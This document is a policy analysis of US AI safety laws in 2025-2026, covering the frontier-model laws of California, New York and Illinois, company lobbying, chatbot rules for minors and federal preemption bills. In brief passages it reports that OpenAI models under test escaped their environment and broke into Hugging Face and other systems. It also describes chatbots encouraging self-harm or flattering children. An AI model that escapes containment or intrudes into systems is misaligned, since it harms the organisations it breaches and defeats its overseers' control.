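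| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
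| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee and access to a state hotline |
| Local AI rules | Overridden | Not mentioned | Overridden |
| Can a federal standard replace the state's? | Yes, if substantially equivalent | Yes, if substantially equivalent | Only if it also requires equally rigorous audits |

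A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one where a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

Few models today are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Analysts expect about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The penalties are small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the most extensive duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce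 the developers' safety duties.

A developer that operates in all three states has to plan for the strictest version of each rule. Suppose it learns on a Monday morning that intruders have stolen a model and injured people with it, and that the danger has passed. Once all three laws are in force, it must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, though California would have allowed it 15 days. In this respect, a mild law in one state does not weaken stricter laws in the others.

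The Illinois audits check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety framework. If a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make weapons, the auditor can check whether it ran the tests. But a company whose framework sets too low a standard for those tests could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. The company must publish a summary of each audit within 30 days, and officials can ask for the full report.

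### Should later states match or go further?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the company's plan "reverse federalism". In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he said large states would "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard" while Congress was deadlocked. He also said California and New York were always going to regulate, so the only question was what kind of rules they would pass.

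Lehane modelled the plan on the technology industry's success with state privacy laws, but he said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong safety rules this time, partly to win public trust. Politico described the laws OpenAI favoured as more permissive than safety advocates wanted, with few penalties and little new liability.

OpenAI has changed its position on how far states should go. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, Lehane (2026) asked states to agree on three elements: published safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned that going beyond them risked "policy creep", and said that federal experts with access to classified information should handle highly technical reviews. By September, OpenAI's own models had broken into another company's systems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*,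 written after that incident, Lehane (2026) said that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acted, and that harmonising rules did not mean freezing them.

Anthropic backs increasingly strict state laws. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. According to Terms.Law, the theory is that each state can go further than the one before and raise standards across the field. In June 2026 the company also urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

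Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. OpenAI would save money if every state had the same rules, and more if those rules were mild. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its competitors. Anthropic replies that its proposals cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue and would spare start-ups. Anthropic would also have to follow such rules, so they would give it an advantage over other large developers only if it could comply more cheaply.

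Much of the political money comes from people and groups close to the companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund Leading the Future, a network of political action committees. By May 2026 the network had spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, who was running for Congress. Brockman is giving his own money, not OpenAI's, but such spending could discourage other legislators from sponsoring strict bills, whatever OpenAI's policy staff say about them.

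Some groups that campaign for stricter state rules receive support connected to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic's employees also gave more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees in Massachusetts while legislators there were considering AI rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). In California, committees backed by Meta and Google put $10.7 million into ten legislative races, and technology companies spent about $40 million on lobbying in 2025, according to an estimate cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*.

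### Did a liability shield affect the Illinois law?

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) compares the opposing bills that the two companies backed in Illinois in spring 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

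A developer that was merely careless would have kept this protection. If its carelessness contributed to 90 deaths, the victims' families could still have sued under ordinary law, but if it contributed to 110, the protection would have applied. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

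Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261. SB 3261 would have created an incident reporting system and required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

The legislature passed neither bill. In May it passed SB 315 instead, unanimously in the House and almost unanimously in the Senate. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did other technology trade groups, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

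SB 315 leaves developers' liability roughly as it was. Illinois would probably have done this even without SB 3444, because California and New York had also passed their laws without new liability for catastrophes. SB 3444 could still have weakened the final law. With one bill reducing liability and another increasing it, a legislator might have settled on leaving it alone as a compromise.

The mild bill might instead have helped the stricter one, if criticism of the shield persuaded OpenAI to support audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, has often clashed with OpenAI and had expected it to push for a law without audits. He told Politico that its support for them looked like a "deliberate reset", perhaps because the company had realised that some of its earlier approach wasn't working. Calvin was guessing at OpenAI's motives from outside, and the company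 may also have seen that SB 315 was going to pass, or concluded that the audits would not cost much. Transformer, which welcomed the law, took the two endorsements as a sign that the companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

SB 3444 most likely had little effect either way. Experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass, and the unanimous House vote for SB 315 suggests that SB 315 did not depend on OpenAI's support.

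California's milder law did not stop Illinois, another large state, from requiring audits less than a year later. Yearly audits had already appeared in SB 1047 and in a bill that Sarah Lightner, a Republican legislator in Michigan, introduced in June 2025. Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had given up, but left out SB 1047's liability and shutdown rules.

### OpenAI's requests and endorsements in California

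In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for attempts to get past another organisation's security and obtain its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements.

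OpenAI was the only major AI developer to have called for changes to SB 53, a law it had lobbied against only a year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the changes could create a "moat" by raising smaller rivals' costs, but might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The effect on smaller rivals would be limited as long as the heaviest duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

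The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, leaving almost no time to act on it. On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, all of which had already passed the legislature.

| Bill | Main provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Criteria for designating independent organisations that can verify AI systems | Law since 9 September |
| AB 1405 | A registry of AI auditors by 2029, with a ban on covered audits by anyone not registered | Law since 9 September |
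| SB 1119 | Age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Probably law since 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Screening of customers and orders by companies that make genetic material | Law since 30 September |

*California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the two audit bills had been signed. The next day, Newsom signed a package for children that restricts chatbots and social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). SB 1119 was probably part of that package. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists AB 1864 among the bills he signed at the end of the month.

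OpenAI's endorsements came too late to help the bills through the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them the same day. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not supported some of the bills earlier and said it changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The Business Software Alliance opposed both audit bills because it expected separate California standards to add to the differences between state rules.

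The audit laws regulate auditors. Any requirement that frontier developers hire one would have to come from another law, as it does in Illinois. But the new rules remove a practical objection to such a requirement, which is that nobody has established who is qualified to do the audits.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that OpenAI is mostly asking for rules that it already follows and that smaller companies would struggle to meet. But a law can stop a company from dropping a practice that becomes expensive. Lehane also wants federal rules to apply only to the few well-resourced developers of the most capable systems, which would exempt many of those smaller companies.

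The sponsors of the three frontier laws have also kept campaigning. In September, they described their laws as the strongest "so far" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked AI developers to agree on a way to limit the pace of development, with outside verification, and said this should not replace government action. But their statement is weak evidence that the laws don't forestall stricter ones, because committed sponsors are the legislators least likely to lose interest once a first law passes.

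### A stricter bill in Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier AI. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess each leading developer's models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a developer's work.

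The bill also includes a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. The separate evaluations would cover what the audit misses, because evaluators would judge the dangers themselves rather than only check whether the developer follows its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit and still receive a damning public evaluation.

Anthropic called the proposal the "clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It also paid for a survey of 1,264 registered voters, and MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reported broad support for the proposed rules. Anthropic had a stake in the bill, which legislators were considering at the time, so the poll is better evidence of the company's lobbying than of what voters would demand.

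OpenAI and Google oppose the AI section of the Massachusetts bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and reassembling the engine. OpenAI says the evaluations would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks. It is hard to predict how long any delay would last, since the bill sets a regular schedule for evaluations and does not let the state halt development because of them.

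In August, OpenAI's policy executives wrote to Massachusetts legislators and asked them to consider a requirement like Illinois's yearly audit instead of the more frequent evaluations in the Massachusetts bill. In his September article, Lehane accordingly supports the bill's "independent audits" but doesn't mention the more frequent evaluations. Illinois's law was the strictest in the country when it passed. Within two months, OpenAI was citing it as a reason for another state to do no more, while Anthropic was treating it as something to improve on.

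The Massachusetts House had passed its own version of the economic bill by 148 to 2, with nothing on frontier AI. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers had been working on a compromise since 30 July and had not agreed by 3 December. If they drop the AI section, it may be because OpenAI's argument for matching Illinois persuaded them, or because the House never voted for the section. The whole bill could also run out of time, as it is one of 12 that legislators are trying to finish before the session ends on 5 January 2027.

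## Did milder chatbot rules displace stricter ones for children?

In October 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the milder of two bills on companion chatbots, and vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064. He considered both bills at the same time and explained his choice in writing. Most weak laws come before or after the strict bills they might have blocked, or pass in a different state.

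### A protocol or a ban

SB 243 defines companion chatbots broadly enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires a company to publish and follow a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to tell users that they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This right makes SB 243 stricter than most permissive framework bills.

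The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of any of six kinds of harmful behaviour. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, engaging in sexual interactions, and putting agreement with a child ahead of the facts or the child's safety.

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot every evening about losing weight. SB 243 requires break reminders but has no rule on eating disorders. AB 1064 would have barred the company from offering the teenager the chatbot if the chatbot might foreseeably encourage disordered eating.

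Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that almost any general-purpose model would fail this test. Diet advice that helps most people can harm someone with an eating disorder, and the company may not know which users have one. The opponents also expected companies to block minors from using tutoring and translation tools. Supporters replied that the bill covered only the worst behaviour and that children had already died after long conversations with chatbots. The opponents' objection to the wording had merit, because a company can make harmful answers rare but can seldom show that its model cannot give one.

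### SB 243 lost its first supporters

Common Sense Media (2025), a group that campaigns for children's safety online, endorsed SB 243 when Senator Steve Padilla introduced it. In July 2025 the bill still required regular outside audits and steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. Pediatricians supported the bill, and a coalition led by TechNet opposed it.

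The final law contains neither requirement. Amendments on 4 September also limited the protections for minors to users whose age the company actually knows, and exempted some video games. The campaign group Tech Oversight withdrew its support, warning in *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025) that the bill would now give parents "a false sense of protection". Common Sense Media and the state's pediatricians also withdrew their support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

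CCIA had opposed SB 243 but later said the bill would make children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products", according to the non-profit newsroom CalMatters (2025). On 19 September, CCIA led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto AB 1064, even though legislators had narrowed that bill too.

*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that two trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, had come to embrace SB 243 as an alternative to the stricter bill. A trade group that wanted a weak law to forestall a strong one would act this way. But the industry did not act together, since TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, kept opposing both bills.

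Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, its highest total since it began in 2010, according to Pasadena Now. It also put $20 million into a political committee that backs candidates who favour deregulating AI. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reported that Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying related to generative AI and technology funding, down from $10 million the year before. Both companies listed AB 1064 among several bills, so these totals do not show how much they spent on it.

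AB 1064 passed the Assembly 60 to 8 and the Senate 31 to 6, and it reached Governor Newsom. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, told the Daily Journal that it "didn't make it to the governor's desk" because social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the session's last week.

### What one veto can show

The milder bill did not stop the stricter one from passing the legislature. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. In Maine, by contrast, rival privacy bills both died. AB 1064 passed with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but legislators did not override Newsom's veto.

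Newsom's veto message gives some evidence that SB 243 helped keep the stricter bill out. He described the harm chatbots had done to children, said "This is why I recently signed SB 243", and listed that law's protections before stating his objection. SB 243 therefore let him reject the stricter bill while pointing to a law he had already signed.

But Newsom's stated objection to AB 1064 was that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and he could have raised that objection even if SB 243 had not existed. In 2024 he vetoed California's first frontier AI bill when he had no milder one to sign. He did, however, sign that bill's milder successor, SB 53, around the same time as SB 243.

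Newsom's office had also been consulted on SB 243's final amendments, according to two people cited by Lima-Strong. He may already have decided against AB 1064 and wanted a bill he could sign instead. In that case, his opposition to AB 1064 shaped the final version of SB 243, rather than SB 243 causing his opposition. One decision is not enough to show which explanation is correct. Evidence that he would have signed AB 1064 if SB 243 had failed would help, as would a comparison of many governors' decisions on strict bills with and without a milder alternative.

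### From the ballot back to the legislature

Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243. Without waiting for that bill, Common Sense Media and OpenAI each proposed a ballot measure, which a governor cannot veto. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version "largely reflected existing law", while Common Sense Media's would have banned children's access to some AI systems. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail. If voters had approved both but given OpenAI's more votes, the milder measure would have legally cancelled the stricter one.

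On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their measures. Common Sense Media (2026) wrote the joint text, which required age checks, parental controls and independent audits, and banned advertising aimed at children. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, conceded much more than it had in its own measure. This fits the bargaining model of why companies accept regulation, since campaigners now had a way around the governor. But Common Sense Media also gave up its proposed right for families to sue, according to a report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

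Other child-safety groups objected that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, LAist reported. The advocacy group Children Now saw "numerous loopholes" in it. Accounts differ on whether the measure would have amended California's constitution or only its statutes, but either way legislators would have found it harder to change than an ordinary law. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, and Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks used the measure's framework for a new bill, SB 1119.

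TechNet then used SB 243 to argue against SB 1119. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), it said that companies were still preparing to comply with SB 243 and that legislators had no evidence of whether it worked. It also objected that SB 1119 would restore audits that legislators had removed from SB 243. Trade groups also said it was premature to pass SB 300, which would tighten SB 243's rule on sexual content.

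SB 1119 became law despite these arguments. The Senate had already passed it 39 to 0 in May, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it. Parsons (2026), in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law*, offers a commercial reason for such support: safeguards cost money, so companies generally want their competitors to have to provide them too.

### Stricter duties but narrower lawsuits

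The table compares SB 1119, in the text published by CalMatters (2026), with the two earlier bills.

| | SB 243, signed 2025 | AB 1064, vetoed 2025 | SB 1119, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection for minors | Disclosure, break reminders and measures against sexual content | No chatbot foreseeably capable of six kinds of harmful behaviour | Risk assessments and reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour |
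| Users who get it | Those the company knows are minors | Known minors at first, and from 2027 anyone not reasonably determined to be an adult | Minors identified by age checks, or all users |
| Time limits | None | None listed | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Independent audits | None | None listed | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 |
| Lawsuits by families | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Allowed | Actual damages only |
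| Penalties that public prosecutors can seek | None specified | Civil penalties | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional |

SB 1119 requires much more of companies than SB 243 does. In the earlier example, the company would have to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging the teenager's disordered eating, and the two-hour limit would apply by default. But the company could keep offering the chatbot even if those measures sometimes failed, which AB 1064 would not have allowed. SB 1119 therefore meets Newsom's objection to AB 1064.

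Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit until 2032. Lecher reported that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the text, however, if a threat is credible and imminent, companies must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

Families' right to sue is narrower than under SB 243. A child must have suffered actual harm, which means serious distress if the harm is emotional and more than $1,000 if it is financial. The final law dropped the punitive damages that an earlier draft allowed. SB 243's $1,000 minimum for damages still applies to its remaining rules, such as the suicide protocol.

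SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but SB 1119's main protections start on 1 July 2027. As written, the bill may therefore leave companies with no duty under either law to give minors break reminders during the first half of 2027.

AB 1064 would have protected known minors from January 2026, 18 months before SB 1119's main duties begin. If SB 243 did help to block it, SB 243 contributed to that delay and to a less demanding test for the most dangerous chatbots. But California also got time limits and audits that the vetoed bill did not include.

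### Which text did other states copy?

Brennen found that most of the chatbot laws states passed in the first half of 2026 built on the 2025 laws in California and New York. New York's law came first and has disclosure and safety rules similar to California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

Unlike Virginia's privacy law, California's template, Padilla's SB 243, did not begin as an industry draft. Child-safety groups supported the bill, and trade groups opposed it until legislators cut it back. But a state that copied the enacted version started from a text without the audits that legislators had removed, so the industry may still have influenced other states' bills.

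California's governor vetoed the stricter bill, AB 1064, but its text still became a model elsewhere. In 2026 New York's legislature passed S 9051, which builds on AB 1064's language. Two California groups then asked for parts of the New York bill to be included in SB 1119, and the Assembly committee suggested aligning the two bills. The final version of SB 1119 requires measures to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. The committee's summary of the June version listed neither rule. The rules may not have come from New York, however, because the ballot measure had contained similar ones.

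## Would a federal framework turn a weak standard into a ceiling?

California passed a mild chatbot law in 2025 and strengthened it within a year. If Congress passed a mild federal law and made it a ceiling, no state could set stricter rules. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed several AI bills that would override state rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. The bills differ in how much state law they would remove and what they would replace it with.

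### How federal law overrides state law

Congress can write a statute that explicitly overrides state law, as it did for airline prices and routes. Courts can also infer an override when nobody could obey both the state and federal rules, or when the state rule would obstruct what Congress wanted to achieve. Sometimes they conclude that Congress has taken over a whole field and left no room for the states, as the Supreme Court did for the registration of foreign nationals in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).

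A lenient federal rule can become a ceiling simply because stricter state law conflicts with it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver hurt in a 1987 Honda sued because the car had no airbag. Federal safety rules at the time let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court blocked the suit 5–4 because it would obstruct the policy of giving carmakers that choice, even though the federal statute had a clause preserving ordinary liability claims. A federal AI law that let developers choose their own safety tests might likewise override a state law that required particular ones.

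A president acting alone cannot override state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, whereas an executive order mainly instructs federal officials. Federal agencies can override state rules by regulation, but only if Congress has given them power over the subject. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore left every state AI law in force. The task force it created has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Officials also need authority from Congress to withhold broadband money, because Congress controls federal spending.

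A law-firm commentary on JD Supra calls the result "managed conflict," in which states keep their authority while federal agencies increasingly assert that existing law is enough. That conflict can still influence legislators. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI act shortly before the state replaced it, though the act was already losing support.

### What would replace the state rules?

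The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes a moratorium, which temporarily pauses state authority, from a federal law that replaces state rules with its own. Both override state law while they last, but a moratorium does not have to give the public any new protection.

| Proposal | State rules it would override | What it would require of developers |
|---|---|---|
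| Moratorium, 2025 | Most rules that restrict AI, for ten years at first and five in a later version | Nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | Compliance with a minimally burdensome national standard |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits every six months |
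| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with no expiry date | Safety frameworks, outside audits and obedience to emergency orders |
| Senate draft, reported in September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Designing products to prevent catastrophic risks, with federal power to block some releases |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that give stronger protection | Safety frameworks, incident reports and obedience to emergency orders |

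The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the moratorium would have let states keep laws that made AI easier to develop or use. After the Senate removed it in July 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but he gave up that December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the lack of a meaningful federal standard.

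The White House then offered Congress a framework. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would let states keep general laws against fraud, laws that protect children, and state control over zoning for AI infrastructure. The framework would therefore not override Missoula County's pause on data centres. But states could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

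Even some opponents of the moratorium want national rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who moved to strike it, has proposed a bill to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", in the words of its full title. The bill would give AI developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

### The June draft reached beyond frontier models

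Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

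The draft exempted laws on how people use or distribute AI, but many state laws do not separate use from development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. California, for example, had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it effectively gave them orders that federal law barred states from giving.

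Suppose a state requires a chatbot company to stop its product from encouraging a teenager's eating disorder. If the company can comply by filtering answers after release, the law probably regulates use. But if the company would realistically have to retrain the model, it could argue that the law regulates development. Bullock thinks the draft might therefore override some child-safety laws and would almost certainly override parts of the Texas AI act and Colorado's 2026 act.

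The draft was stricter than the state frontier laws in some respects and weaker in others. It would have required audits twice as often as Illinois does, by federally licensed auditors. But it would have given developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, objected in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn the floor set by state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

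### The FRONTIER Act has a narrower override

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge now supports it because its sponsors limited the override to catastrophic-risk issues that the federal rules address. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

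The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors and apply general laws. California's SB 1119 would probably survive because it protects children who use chatbots, but the frequent outside evaluations in the Massachusetts bill would not, because they count as outside audits.

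The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would displace existing state laws. It could refer only to duties that states add after the act passes, or to any duties beyond those in the act. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. However, a court would start with the bill's wording and might reach a different conclusion.

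The three areas also leave out some stricter rules. New York's original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Such a ban is not a rule on disclosure, audits or incident reports, so the bill would not expressly override it. Oddly, states could lose their mild disclosure laws but keep the power to ban releases. A developer could still argue that a ban conflicted with the federal system, as Honda argued about airbags.

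In other places, the bill's override covers more than its requirements do. The requirements apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the override on incident reporting covers any "AI model". A state could not use an AI-specific law to make the developer of a smaller model report a security incident, even though the act would not require a report.

### How strict would the federal standard be?

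The FRONTIER Act is stricter than most permissive framework bills. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a federally licensed auditor to assess whether their safeguards were good enough, a question the Illinois audits do not cover.

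The auditor would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit a dangerous model that people expected to be very useful. It would also require auditors to compare benefits such as faster drug discovery with a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, and there is no agreed way for them to do this.

The largest developers could owe up to $1 million for each day they violated the assessment rules. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state frontier laws gives officials.

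Much of the standard would depend on federal officials. The Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the auditors. If it wrote weak requirements, the override would still stop states from adding their own. Officials could by regulation raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exempt more developers, but they could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the act to them.

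States would keep a role in enforcement. Attorneys general who opted in could receive the auditors' reports and sue the largest developers under the federal assessment rules, though a federal suit over the same violation would take priority. They could not use this power to require more of developers than the federal act does.

The bill would also override state law by making licensed auditors immune from suits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. If a careless auditor approved weak safeguards and people died, their families could not sue that auditor under state law. The government could revoke the auditor's licence, but that would not compensate anyone.

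### Congress after the midterm elections

Break-ins by OpenAI's models in July added to the pressure for federal rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

That month, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies could challenge a decision to block a model in court. Cruz had earlier pushed for an override without a meaningful federal standard, so getting an override now seems to require greater concessions. This fits the bargaining model of why companies accept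 regulation, in which opponents who can credibly fight get a better offer. But the break-ins and the growing abilities of AI may have changed senators' minds regardless of any bargaining.

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, so floors have some Republican support. The final text would need to protect stricter state laws explicitly, because courts can infer a ceiling its sponsors did not intend.

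Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between state laws. A bill that broadly overrides state laws and imposes few federal duties now looks unlikely to pass. A strict federal floor would also face obstacles, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto it. Democrats could offer to override state laws in return for stronger federal rules.

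### When states accept a federal standard

States can reduce duplication without losing control. California and New York let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal one is substantially equivalent. The state decides whether to accept that standard, a choice it would lose under a federal override.

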